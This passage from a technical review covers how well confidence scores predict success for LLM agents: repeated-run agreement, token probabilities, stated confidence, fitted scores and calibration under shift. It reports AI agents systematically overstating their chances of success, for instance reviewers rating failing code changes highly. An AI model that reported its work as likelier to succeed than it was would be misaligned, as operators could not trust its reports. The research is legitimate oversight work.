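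These action scores ignore the details of each call, so two runs that refund different orders can still get a perfect agreement score. A sixth score avoids this by using a Gemini model to compare both transcripts and classify whether they reached the same outcome. Bouchard and Chauhan checked 1,365 of the model's classifications against the final databases. Of the pairs it labeled equivalent, 88% were, and it found 93% of all equivalent pairs.

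The table shows the average AUROC over the twenty combinations of model and task set. For each combination, Bouchard and Chauhan used the best score of each kind.

| Kind of score | Scores to choose from | Extra runs | Average AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 12 | 0 | 0.628 | 0.725 |
| Self-assessment | 2 | 0 | 0.691 | 0.885 |
| Agreement of actions | 4 | 3 | 0.705 | 0.849 |
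| Agreement of final messages | 1 | 3 | 0.603 | 0.832 |
| Agreement of outcomes | 1 | 3 | 0.686 | 0.868 |

Three extra runs therefore improved on self-assessment by an average of only 0.014. Even this comparison is not quite fair, because an operator has to choose a score before knowing the results, and picking the best of several noisy results makes a kind of score look better than it is. On the τ²-bench tasks, for example, picking the best token-probability score separately for each combination gave an average of 0.62, while using the best single score throughout gave 0.53.

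The outcome comparison has no such advantage because it had only one version. Its average of 0.686 is more fairly compared with the average for P(True) alone, which was about 0.64 over the same twenty combinations. This suggests that the extra runs bring a real but modest benefit.

The scores behind these averages also differed widely between tasks. P(True) scored between 0.75 and 0.85 on BFCL-v4, but between 0.23 and 0.66 on the airline tasks. Repetition helped most clearly for Qwen3.5-9B on the airline tasks, where agreement of outcomes scored 0.868 and the better of the two self-assessments scored 0.430.

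### When the aggregation rule reverses the ranking

The token-probability scores did worst partly because no way of combining the steps worked everywhere. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecom tasks, the mean sequence probability of the steps had an AUROC of 0.725. With the same model, runs and underlying probabilities, using only the first step lowered the AUROC to 0.228, so failed runs usually scored higher than successful ones.

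The same rule can also work on one task set and do worse than chance on another. The minimum of the length-corrected step probabilities scored 0.72 for gpt-4o-mini on the retail tasks but 0.24 on telecom. An operator who chose this rule from the retail results and used it to filter telecom runs would keep more failures than if they had picked runs at random.

Many of these reversals may be due to chance. Of the 240 token-probability results, 91 were below 0.5, but only 21 had 95% intervals entirely below it. Fifteen of those 21 were on telecom, so the problem seems to be real at least there.

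Bouchard and Chauhan tried several more elaborate weighting rules modeled on SAUP, but the best averaged 0.434 on τ²-bench, which is worse than guessing. They did not test SAUP itself, because it needs separate records of the agent's thoughts and, in its learned version, labels for each situation.

### When runs agree because they all fail

Agreement between runs was also a poor confidence signal in some cases, mainly where the model rarely succeeded. On the telecom tasks, gpt-4o-mini succeeded 11% of the time, and agreement between outcomes had an AUROC of 0.342. Qwen2.5-7B failed all four runs on 31 of the 50 airline tasks, and agreement between the sets of actions it took had an AUROC of 0.22.

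Repeated runs can fail in the same way, just as repeated samples can contain the same error. To study this, Bouchard and Chauhan grouped pairs of runs on τ²-bench by whether each run had succeeded. The Gemini model judged the outcomes equivalent in 95% of pairs where both runs succeeded, 40% where both failed, and 22% where only one succeeded. The 22% must partly reflect errors in the comparison or the grading.

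Failed runs agree less often than successful ones because there are usually more ways to fail than to succeed. This makes agreement a useful confidence signal when a model succeeds reasonably often, but at low success rates agreement is hard to interpret. Average agreement was 0.40 both on tasks that a model never solved in four runs and on tasks that it solved in only some runs. A low score can therefore mean either that the model could solve the task with another attempt or that it can't solve it at all.

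### How much the comparison can support

Most differences between individual scores are too uncertain to rank the scores. The typical 95% interval extended 0.10 on either side of the AUROC in combinations with at least 20 successes and 20 failures, and 0.17 in the other eight combinations. On the airline tasks, the best agreement score beat the best self-assessment for all five models, but the interval for the difference excluded zero only for Qwen3.5-9B.

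Bouchard and Chauhan also tested a much simpler predictor, the number of turns in each τ²-bench run, treating shorter runs as more likely to have succeeded. Its AUROC averaged about 0.66 over the fifteen combinations, compared with 0.59 for P(True) and 0.68 for agreement of outcomes. On the airline tasks, the turn count beat every confidence score for three of the five models. Failed runs were often longer, perhaps because the agent kept trying to recover.

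Some of the confidence scores may therefore be partly measuring length, as they can for written answers. The study did not combine them with the turn count, so it doesn't show how much they would add to the turn count alone. The turn count isn't always reliable, since it scored 0.40 for gpt-4o-mini on telecom. But it takes almost no computation, so a confidence score isn't worth using if it doesn't outperform the turn count on an operator's own tasks.

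The repeated runs on τ²-bench also involve a simulated customer, played by gpt-4.1-mini. The customer's replies change when the agent's messages change, so agreement measures the stability of the whole conversation, not just of the agent. Bouchard and Chauhan tried to isolate the agent's part by keeping gpt-4o-mini's airline transcripts fixed and sampling its next action five times at each of 647 points. The best agreement score from this test had an AUROC of 0.588, but there were only 12 successful runs, too few to tell whether agreement among the agent's own choices helps predict success. A deployed agent can't repeat a conversation with a real customer to measure agreement.

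None of these scores was a reliable probability without adjustment. P(True) had an expected calibration error ranging from 0.10 to 0.56, so an operator would have to calibrate it on completed runs before applying a threshold.

### Fitting a score to completed runs

An operator who has to collect completed runs anyway can also use them to learn how to combine the step scores. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) proposes a method that does this from a single run. Its target is the final outcome, so it doesn't have to assume that steps are independent or that failures are permanent.

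The method works in three steps:

1. Record the log-probability of every token the model wrote during the run.
2. Summarize these with 48 features. Some describe how confidence changes from step to step, some how much it varies within a step, and some the first and last steps. Others describe the run's structure, such as its number of steps.
3. Compute the confidence as σ(w · x + b), the same formula as a linear probe's, where x is now the list of features and the weights w and the constant b are fitted to runs marked as successes or failures.

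For run A in the earlier example, the features would include its high average confidence and the sudden drop at the third step. The fitted weights would depend on how often runs with such a drop had failed. One version of the method keeps all 48 features, and a reduced version drops those that add little.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on eight benchmarks with agents that write Python code to call tools. A Gemini model graded the results, and its grades matched those of human experts on 90% to 95% of a sample. The table compares the reduced version with simpler single-run scores on SimpleQA, GPQA and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam), a set of very hard questions from many fields.

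| Score | SimpleQA, ECE | SimpleQA, AUROC | GPQA, ECE | GPQA, AUROC | HLE, ECE | HLE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.655 | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.656 | 0.614 |
| Token probability, all steps | 0.110 | 0.692 | 0.414 | 0.649 | 0.685 | 0.551 |
| Token probability, last step | 0.101 | 0.699 | 0.424 | 0.614 | 0.686 | 0.604 |
| Last step, rescaled | 0.071 | 0.698 | 0.139 | 0.610 | 0.436 | 0.628 |
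| Fitted to the whole run | 0.068 | 0.752 | 0.102 | 0.706 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

The fitted score had the best ranking and calibration on all three benchmarks. On SimpleQA and GPQA, it improved on a rescaled last-step score mainly in ranking, with AUROC gains of 0.05 and 0.10 respectively. Rescaling alone had removed much of the calibration error.

The large improvement in calibration on HLE is less impressive than it looks. The rescaling method divides a score's logit by a constant, which can move a high score toward 0.5 but not below it. The agent evidently failed most HLE questions, so its confidence needed to be far below 0.5. The fitted score can go that low because it includes the constant b. Fitting a similar constant for the last-step score would have made the comparison stricter. With an AUROC of 0.644, even the fitted score was only moderately good at distinguishing right HLE answers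 from wrong ones.

The simple model suits the small amount of data operators are likely to have. When trained on 100 to 400 runs from SimpleQA, it had lower average error and varied less than neural networks and other more flexible models. The most useful features differed by task. On GPQA, they mostly described the first and last steps, while on SimpleQA they were spread more evenly across the run. This may be why no fixed rule worked everywhere in Bouchard and Chauhan's comparison.

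It also limits how far a fitted score can be reused. A score trained on SimpleQA worked slightly better on HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, than one trained on HotpotQA itself. But on GPQA its ECE was 0.304, compared with 0.102 for a score trained on GPQA. When Zhang and colleagues moved a score from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro to HLE, its AUROC was 0.645, as good as that of a score trained on HLE, but its ECE rose from 0.031 to 0.504. Since the ranking carried over and only the probabilities were off, the operator could probably correct much of the error with a modest number of marked runs from the new task.

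For a harder test, Zhang and colleagues trained a general score on seven benchmarks and applied it to GAIA, a set of open-ended tasks that require planning and tools. The general score had an ECE of 0.118, compared with 0.142 for a score trained on GAIA itself. But its AUROC was lower, at 0.647 compared with 0.686, and its Brier score was slightly worse. A general score may therefore be a reasonable starting point for an operator with no completed runs, but a score trained on the agent's own tasks ranks runs better.

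Only GAIA, of the eight benchmarks, was designed mainly to test agents, and the others mostly ask questions with a definite answer. Zhang and colleagues also did not compare their method with repeated runs. Their results show that a fitted score can improve on simpler single-run scores, but not whether it would work as well as agreement between runs on tasks like those in τ²-bench, where an agent changes a customer's records. Their method also requires token probabilities for every action, which many commercial interfaces do not provide for tool calls.

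## Confidence during a run and after tool results

A score computed after a run can keep a wrong answer from reaching a customer, but it can't recover the cost of the run or undo a payment the agent made halfway through. To step in earlier, an operator needs a score that predicts failure while the agent is still working.

### Weak signals until the last step

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied when confidence becomes informative during long research tasks. They gave five open-weight models, with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, tools for searching the web and reading pages. The questions came from BrowseComp (whose answers are hard to find online), its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-zh, and the text-only part of HLE. Each model attempted every question eight times, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt, and stated a confidence from 0 to 100 at each step.

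To compare runs of different lengths, Li and colleagues measured progress as a fraction of the run and left out runs of fewer than 11 steps. At each point, they tested how well stated confidence and several token-probability scores predicted whether the final answer would be correct. Stated confidence did best throughout, but its mean AUROC across the 15 model-benchmark combinations was only 0.60 halfway through and still below 0.70 at 90% of the run. It rose to 0.85 at the last step.

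Taking the lowest confidence stated so far raised the AUROC halfway through a run only slightly, to 0.62. Classifiers trained on five signals together never beat stated confidence alone.

The wording of the request may explain some of the weakness. Before each tool call, the agent estimated how likely the call was to return useful information, rather than how likely the final answer was to be correct. With one model, Li and colleagues also tried two prompts that asked for the probability that continuing on the current path would lead to the correct answer. On the two browsing benchmarks, prediction was still weak early and improved sharply at the end.

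Even at the last step, the models' confidence was far too high to use as a probability. It averaged 65%, while only 31% of the runs succeeded. The ECE was 0.34, equal to the gap between average confidence and the success rate, so the models must have been overconfident at almost every level of confidence. The ECE at the halfway point was 0.46, but this figure means less because it compares a forecast about the next tool call with the outcome of the whole run.

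### Switching paths

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signals to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one BrowseComp question, the agent had to name a person who was headmaster of a school from the 1940s to the 1960s, taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s. The table shows the agent's successful search.

| Step | Action | Stated confidence |
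|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for headmasters who became ambassadors | 70% |
| 2 | Reword that search | 65% |
| 3 | Switch to headmasters whose students won a Nobel Prize | 60% |
| 4 | Switch again, combining the Nobel Prize with the ambassador | 55% |
| 5 | Read the Wikipedia page on Francis L. Bartels | 85% |
| 6 | Search for Nobel laureates from his school | 90% |
| 7 | Confirm the answer | 95% |

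An operator who stopped runs when confidence fell below 60% would have stopped this one at step 4, just before the agent found the answer. The drop in confidence was reasonable because the first searches were leading nowhere, but the agent was about to abandon those searches, so the drop indicated little about how the run would end. Prompts about the current path have the same problem, because a model can correctly predict that its current path will fail and still solve the task another way.

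Li and colleagues detected switches by searching for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". They found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. On HLE, the figures were 37% and 1.3. All of these figures are probably too low, because the search found only 76% of the switches that human readers marked in a sample.

Confidence became more informative after the last switch. For GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp questions of medium difficulty, the AUROC of confidence was 0.54 one step before the last switch and 0.82 five steps after it. Easy and hard questions showed the same pattern, so question difficulty can't be the whole explanation. However, the later measurement also comes nearer the end of the run, when the agent has gathered more evidence, so the comparison does not separate the effect of settling on a path from the effect of being further along.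 The result also can't guide a running agent, because nobody knows which switch is the last until the run is over.

### One final estimate against eight runs

For two of the models, Li and colleagues also computed ten agreement scores from the eight attempts at each question. On both browsing benchmarks, the confidence stated at the end of a single run had a higher AUROC than any of the ten. On BrowseComp, for example, stated confidence scored 0.904 and 0.915 for the two models, while the best agreement scores were 0.862 and 0.844. But on HLE, the best agreement score beat stated confidence by 0.02 for one model and 0.08 for the other.

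These results don't settle which method carries more information, because Li and colleagues do not state what outcome the agreement scores had to predict. Stated confidence gives a number for each run, while an agreement score such as the diversity of the answers gives one number for the whole question. Suppose four of eight attempts at a question are right. If the test was to predict whether each attempt was right, the agreement score would give all eight the same value and could not separate the right attempts from the wrong ones, whereas stated confidence could. If the test was to predict whether the most common answer was right, this limit would not affect the agreement score, but the two methods would then have been tested on different outcomes.

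The comparison shows that a final stated confidence can be a strong signal on long research tasks. Li and colleagues did not combine it with agreement, so it remains unclear whether doing so would help. On short questions, Del and colleagues found that combining the two worked better than using either alone. Li and colleagues also used the final confidence to decide when to restart a run, which worked better than intervening partway through.

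### Coding tasks and lasting changes

A research agent can easily drop a bad idea because searching and reading leave the web unchanged. But if a coding agent deletes a file or builds on a faulty design early on, its later steps have to work with the result. Li and colleagues therefore expected early confidence to be more informative on coding tasks. They tested this on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The table compares the AUROC of stated confidence on these tasks with its average over the three research benchmarks.

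| Model | Research, halfway | Research, end | TerminalBench, halfway | TerminalBench, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.583 | 0.855 | 0.655 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0.585 | 0.851 | 0.781 | 0.866 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.594 | 0.852 | 0.717 | 0.789 |

The early signal was better on TerminalBench for all three models. Path switches were rarer there, at 2.1 per run compared with 8.5 on BrowseComp, which fits the explanation. But a command line also returns error messages and test results, so the agent can see how its work is going. Better feedback could account for some of the improvement even if lasting changes had no effect.

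A second study of coding agents found much weaker signals. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where an agent has to fix a problem in a large software project, usually by changing several files. For each task, one agent did the work and a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. The second agent could read files but could not run code or tests. It made its estimates under four conditions:

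- **Before the work:** it saw the task and the original code.
- **During the work:** it saw the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the run.
- **Standard review:** it saw the finished change and judged whether it was correct.
- **Adversarial review:** it saw the same change but had instructions to look for bugs before giving a number.

The table shows the average estimate and the AUROC for each model.

| Estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex, average | AUROC | Gemini 3 Pro, average | AUROC | Claude Opus 4.5, average | AUROC |
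|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| At 25% | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| At 50% | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| At 75% | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Standard review | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Adversarial review | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| **Actual success rate** | **0.35** | | **0.22** | | **0.27** | |

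Nearly all the estimates were too high. Across all models and conditions, 62% of the estimates for failing cases were 0.7 or more, while only 11% of those for successful cases were below 0.3. In the standard review, 72% of failing cases received 0.7 or more.

Estimates fell during the work for successful and failed runs alike. Claude's average estimate dropped to 0.17 at the 75% mark, below its true success rate, but was 0.61 when the reviewer saw the finished change. The reviewer was apparently reassured by plausible code whether or not it worked. In one task, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success before starting because it saw that the solution depended on an exact setting name that it might not know. The reviewer gave 82% after reading a reasonable-looking change, but the change failed.

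For all three models, the estimate made before the work ranked tasks slightly better than the standard review did, despite being based on less information. The differences were well within the margin of error. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 afterward.

Adversarial review lowered the share of failing cases rated 0.7 or more from 72% to 45%. In one failing case, a standard reviewer rated its confidence in a one-line change that added a field to a search at 85%. The adversarial reviewer followed the field further through the program, found that a later function would leave it out of the results, and rated its confidence at 25%.

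When most confidence estimates are too high, lowering them improves calibration even if the reviewer isn't finding more bugs. With GPT-5.2-Codex, adversarial review lowered estimates by about the same amount for successes (0.11) and failures (0.12). Rescaling the standard review's scores gave an ECE of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for adversarial review, but the ranking remained poor. With Gemini and Claude, estimates fell further for failures than for successes, as they should if the reviewer is finding real bugs, but neither difference was statistically significant. Adversarial review cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for standard review.

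The two studies therefore disagree about how informative early confidence is on coding tasks. They used different models and benchmarks, and in Li and colleagues' study the working agent reported its own confidence during the run. A second agent reading the record may miss something the working agent knows. Still, lasting changes alone evidently do not make early confidence reliable.

### Checkpoints and the step number

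A live monitor can't identify the halfway point of a run because the run's total length isn't known yet. Lin and colleagues therefore also analyzed confidence by step number. At each step, they asked the agent for the probability that the whole task would succeed, which avoids the ambiguity of asking about the next action or the current path.

Lin and colleagues' overall measure, trajectory-checkpoint ECE (TC-ECE), is the ECE computed over the estimates from every step of every run, each paired with the final outcome of its run. Because pooling lets errors at different steps cancel, they also report average confidence minus the success rate, separately for early and late steps. A positive difference means overconfidence. They used HotpotQA questions that require several lookups, with a limit of six steps, and tasks in ALFWorld, the simulated household, with a limit of 50.

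| Task and model | Success rate | TC-ECE | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.66 | 0.125 | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.72 | 0.248 | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.51 | 0.209 | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.32 | 0.650 | +0.30 | +0.83 |

All four agents became more overconfident late in the run, although Gemini's late figure rests on only 13 checkpoints. For Qwen2.5-32B, the pooled figure of 0.125 combined early estimates that were too low with late ones that were much too high. A standard recalibration of the pooled estimates reduced TC-ECE to 0.028 but left the late gaps almost unchanged. An operator who relied on the recalibrated estimates would still trust an agent too much at the end of a long run.

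Part of the drift toward overconfidence is a selection effect. In ALFWorld, successful runs usually finish early, while failing ones continue toward the step limit. The share of remaining runs that will succeed therefore falls as the step number rises, so an agent that keeps giving the same estimate becomes overconfident.

For the same reason, the step number alone can predict failure. Lin and colleagues compared stated confidence with a simple model that used only the step number. In ALFWorld, the step number had an AUROC of 0.755 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.768 for Llama-3.1-8B, while stated confidence had 0.533 and 0.293. Llama's confidence was higher in failing runs than in successful ones, so an operator would have done better to ignore it. On HotpotQA, where most runs had similar lengths, the step number was much less useful. Stated confidence ranked Gemini's runs clearly better than the step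 number did, but for Qwen2.5-32B the difference was too small to be sure of.

The ALFWorld runs also show why a late warning is of limited use. Lin and colleagues used a planner built into the environment to check whether each action had moved the agent farther from its goal. The first such mistake came about a third of the way through Qwen's runs and a fifth of the way through Llama's. At that step, both models gave their chosen action a confidence of about 0.85. In roughly 60% of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the mistake. But it went on to complete the task in only 10% of them with Qwen and 8% with Llama, mostly because it had used up too many of its 50 steps.

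### What the model's probabilities leave out

After a tool call, the agent's next words depend on the text the tool returned. If a stock tool returns "12 units available", the model will probably write "12" with near certainty. That probability only describes how the model continues the text, so it can be high even when the warehouse doesn't have 12 units.

A tool's output can be stale, partial or wrong. A stock tool may return yesterday's count, and an order search may return only the first 20 orders without indicating that there are more. If the stock tool is right 90% of the time and the model copies its result correctly 99% of the time, the answer is right about 89% of the time, even though the token probability may be 0.99.

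An old date, a note that there are more pages or a conflict with another result can reveal a problem with a tool result and lower the model's confidence. But if a stale result looks exactly like a fresh one, the network receives the same input and produces the same token probabilities and activations, so neither a token-probability score nor a probe can distinguish them. Stated confidence can differ only through random sampling. Calibrating on past outcomes could lower every such score to 0.89, which would be right on average but would not show which answers are wrong.

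### Search results and error messages

Tools also change how confident a model is when it makes a mistake. In *The Confidence Dichotomy* (ACL 2026), Xuan, Zeng and colleagues distinguish evidence tools, such as web search, from verification tools, such as a program that runs code. They tested Qwen2.5-3B on factual questions with search and on mathematics problems with code. For each question set, they compared the model without tools, the model prompted to use the tool, and a version trained to use it by reinforcement learning. The table shows the average stated confidence on questions that all three versions got wrong, so lower is better.

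| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool, by instruction | Tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Models became more confident in their wrong answers when they used search and less confident when they ran code. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because a failed program usually returns an error message, while a search returns results even when none of them answers the question. The model may treat finding results, or just searching, as evidence that its answer is right.

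The effect is narrower than "overconfidence" and "calibration" might suggest, because the measure includes only wrong answers. Search training raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 15.5% to 43.1%, which by itself narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. Even with code, the model still gave its wrong answers a confidence of almost 0.9. A program can also run without errors and solve the wrong problem. Because the search questions were factual and the code questions were mathematical, the experiment does not fully separate the effect of the tool type from that of the task type.

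Xuan and colleagues' remedy is to reward the agent during training for both a correct answer and a suitable confidence. An earlier method gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts the squared error of the confidence. But under that rule, a correct answer with zero confidence earns 0 points, the same as a wrong answer with zero confidence. An agent can then settle for giving wrong answers and admitting it. The new reward keeps the two outcomes apart. If q is the stated confidence, the agent receives

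1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²) for a correct answer, and −β₂q² for a wrong one

where β₁ and β₂ set how much confidence matters. With both at 1, a correct answer earns 1.96 at a confidence of 0.8 and 1 at zero. A wrong answer loses 0.64 at 0.8 and earns nothing at zero. When the two weights are equal, an agent that cannot change its chance of success earns the most on average by stating its true probability of being right.

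For Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions, the earlier reward cut ECE from 0.528 to 0.091, but accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%. The new reward reduced ECE less, to 0.303, but raised accuracy slightly to 45.5%. AUROC rose from 0.600 to 0.699, so the new reward did more than lower the model's confidence overall. On SimpleQA-verified, which was outside the training data, ECE fell from 0.610 to 0.192. The same approach helped with code, but ECE on the AIME problems remained above 0.5. All the models had between 3 and 7 billion parameters. The method requires access to the model's training, so an operator using a commercial model can't apply it.

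### Loops and mismatches

An agent's actions can show signs of failure even when every sentence it writes has a high probability. Suppose a support agent tells a customer to restart the phone, the customer replies that this didn't help, and the agent repeats the instruction twice. Each repetition may be easier for the model to predict than the last, so the token probabilities may rise while the conversation makes no progress.

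Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, built a score that combines token probabilities with signs of this kind. For each step, it uses four quantities:

- **Surprisal, U:** the average negative log-probability of the less predictable words, leaving out numbers and common words such as "the".
- **Repetition, D_rep:** the similarity in meaning between the agent's message and a recent one, multiplied by the share of words they have in common.
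- **Tool mismatch, D_tool:** the difference in meaning between a tool call and its result.
- **User mismatch, D_user:** the difference in meaning between the agent's message and the user's reply.

The risk of a step is the largest of these after weighting:

r = max(U, α × D_rep, β × D_tool, γ × D_user)

If the third request to restart the phone has a semantic similarity of 0.95 to the second and shares 90% of its words, D_rep is 0.86. With α = 1, the step's risk is at least 0.86 even if U is close to zero. The run's score combines the highest step risk with the average of the riskiest steps, so a long stretch of normal conversation doesn't hide a short breakdown.

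Tayebati and colleagues tested TRACER on τ²-bench with two Gemini models and gpt-4.1-mini. It had the best AUROC in all nine combinations of model and task set, ranging from 0.67 to 0.81 and averaging 0.73. Semantic entropy averaged 0.61, token entropy 0.57 and stated confidence 0.51. TRACER had the advantage of weights fitted to runs from the same benchmark. The test did not include the number of turns as a baseline, although it rivaled the confidence scores in Bouchard and Chauhan's study. Since a longer run has more chances to contain a high-risk step, some of TRACER's success may come from run length.

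With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TRACER raised an alarm within the first 20% of the run in 68% of failed airline tasks and 97% of failed retail and telecom tasks. These early warnings are hard to assess because Tayebati and colleagues give no corresponding rate for successful runs. A monitor that raised an alarm at the first step of every run would catch 100% of failures but couldn't distinguish them from successes.

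Leaving out numbers could make the formula mistake ordinary work for a loop, because an agent that looks up order 1001 and then order 1002 uses the same remaining words in both calls. It also makes the surprisal term ignore any doubt about a refund amount. The tool mismatch compares only meanings, so "12 units available" fits a question about stock equally well whether the count is from today or last week.

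Li and colleagues also found that behavior was more informative than stated confidence partway through a run. They had a second model, GLM-5.1, read GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs in progress and look for patterns such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, its assessment had an AUROC of 0.680, compared with 0.560 for the agent's stated confidence. By the end, stated confidence did better, with an AUROC of 0.933 compared with 0.806. An operator might therefore watch for such patterns during a run and use stated confidence once the agent has finished.

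### When every run reads the same source

Repeating a task can reveal that a model sometimes misreads a tool result, but it is much less useful for detecting that the result itself is wrong. Suppose a stock tool reports whether an item is available and is right 90% of the time. If ten runs receive the same answer and read it correctly, they will agree even if the tool is wrong. Their agreement therefore provides no evidence that the tool is right, and the shared answer still has a 90% chance of being correct.

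A wrong tool result repeated across runs is like the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied, except that the mistake comes from outside the model. A better model would not remove it, and might make agreement between runs more misleading by copying the wrong result more reliably. Storing tool results and reusing them across runs saves money but gives every run the same mistake. Calling the tool again helps only if its errors change from one call to the next, as they might when a connection fails but not when a database is out of date.

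Comparing runs is more likely to help research agents because each run can choose its own searches. One run may find a page that contradicts another run's source, and that disagreement would be informative. But search engines tend to return the same popular pages, and several pages may have copied one original error. The eight runs in Li and colleagues' study could follow different paths, but the study did not test how a shared bad source affects agreement between runs.

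Unlike rereading the first source, checking a second can justify higher confidence in an answer. Suppose the stock tool and a separate inventory record are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Both will be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so when they agree, the answer is right in 81 of 82 cases, or about 99%. If the inventory record takes its numbers from the stock tool, the chance that the answer is right stays at 90%, so the operator has to know where each system gets its data.

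## When deployment differs from training

An agent's confidence score is calibrated only for a particular population of cases, and it can lose its calibration when the cases change. The score may therefore be unreliable even when we know where each tool gets its data.

Suppose an operator checks a large log and finds that answers with a score of 0.8 were right 80% of the time. Of these answers, 90% were to easy questions, with 85% correct, and 10% were to hard ones, with 35% correct:

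0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.80

The shop then opens a self-service page that handles most of the simple requests. Among the answers that now score 0.8, 30% are to easy questions and 70% to hard ones:

0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.50

The model is as good as before on each kind of question, but a score of 0.8 now means a 50% chance of being right instead of 80%. Suppose a wrong refund costs 50 dollars and a clarifying question costs 15. At a score of 0.8, acting without asking used to cost 10 dollars on average, less than asking, but it now costs 25 dollars, which is more than asking.

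A score that gave 0.85 to the easy cases and 0.35 to the hard ones would have stayed calibrated under any mix of the two. The score in the example fails because it gives the same number to cases with very different success rates. An operator can look for this problem before deployment by checking calibration separately for each type of request.

### Three kinds of change

The same calculation can be written for any score s, with g standing for the kind of case:

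P(correct | s) = Σ_g P(g | s) × P(correct | g, s)

When only the inputs change, as in the example, the shares P(g | s) change but the success rate within each kind of case stays the same. An operator who can recognize each kind of case can then calculate the new 50% from the old success rates and the new shares, without grading any new answers.

The relation between the score and correctness can also change. Suppose the shop shortens its return period from 60 days to 30, but the agent's instructions still contain the old rule. The agent gets the same requests and gives the same answers with the same confidence, but more of them are wrong. The drop in accuracy isn't visible in the inputs or outputs, so the operator has to grade new answers to detect it.

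Finally, someone may change the model after a correction has been fitted to its confidence scores. The same question can then get a different answer and a different score, so the old correction may no longer apply. The operator can often refit the correction by rerunning old questions with known answers.

### Temperature scaling fitted on old data

Temperature scaling is the simplest common way to correct an overconfident score. It divides the score's logit by a constant T, which the operator chooses to give the best fit to a set of marked answers:

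corrected score = σ(z / T), where z = ln(p / (1 − p))

With T = 2, a raw score of 0.94 becomes 0.80. The correction keeps the scores in the same order and assumes that one T suits every case. In the example above, the answers that now score 0.80 are right half the time. No finite T can lower 0.94 to 0.5. Adding a constant could, but fitting it, as Zhang, Xiong and Wu did for agent runs, requires graded answers from the new population.

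In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested temperature scaling on neural networks that classified images, newsgroup posts and online ads. They distorted the images in 16 ways, each at five strengths. Temperature scaling kept ECE low on slightly distorted images, but ECE rose considerably as the distortion increased. In the ad data, they replaced some of the categories describing each case with random ones, and temperature scaling then gave a worse Brier score than no correction.

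Ovadia and colleagues tested classifiers and found that methods with better calibration on ordinary data did not usually have better calibration on shifted data. These classifiers are much simpler than today's language models, but the result shows why a good calibration score on ordinary test data is weak evidence of good calibration under new conditions.

One possible remedy is to adjust the correction as the data change. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021) proposes estimating the size of a shift by comparing the model's outputs on the new data with its outputs on deliberately corrupted data. This could help when unfamiliar inputs produce unusual outputs, but it could not detect the shop's new return policy, which leaves the outputs unchanged.

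### Stated confidence trained on one kind of task

Developers can also train a model to state better confidences, but the training covers only some tasks. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the squared-error reward that Xuan and colleagues later tried to improve. For a model with a chance p of being right and a stated confidence q, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

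The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals the true chance of success p, where it equals p². A model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that likelihood accurately. But p² rises slowly when p is small. Raising the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03 to the best possible expected reward, compared with 0.1 under a reward for correctness alone. This weaker incentive may help explain why Xuan and colleagues saw accuracy fall under this reward.

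Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer it were often missing, so the model had to recognize when it lacked evidence. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six unfamiliar datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

For comparison, they trained the same model for correctness alone and tried several ways of scoring its answers, including its stated confidence, the average probability of its answer tokens, a linear probe and a classifier built from a second 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows the results.

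| Score | HotpotQA, ECE | HotpotQA, AUROC | Unfamiliar tasks, ECE | Unfamiliar tasks, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, before training | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
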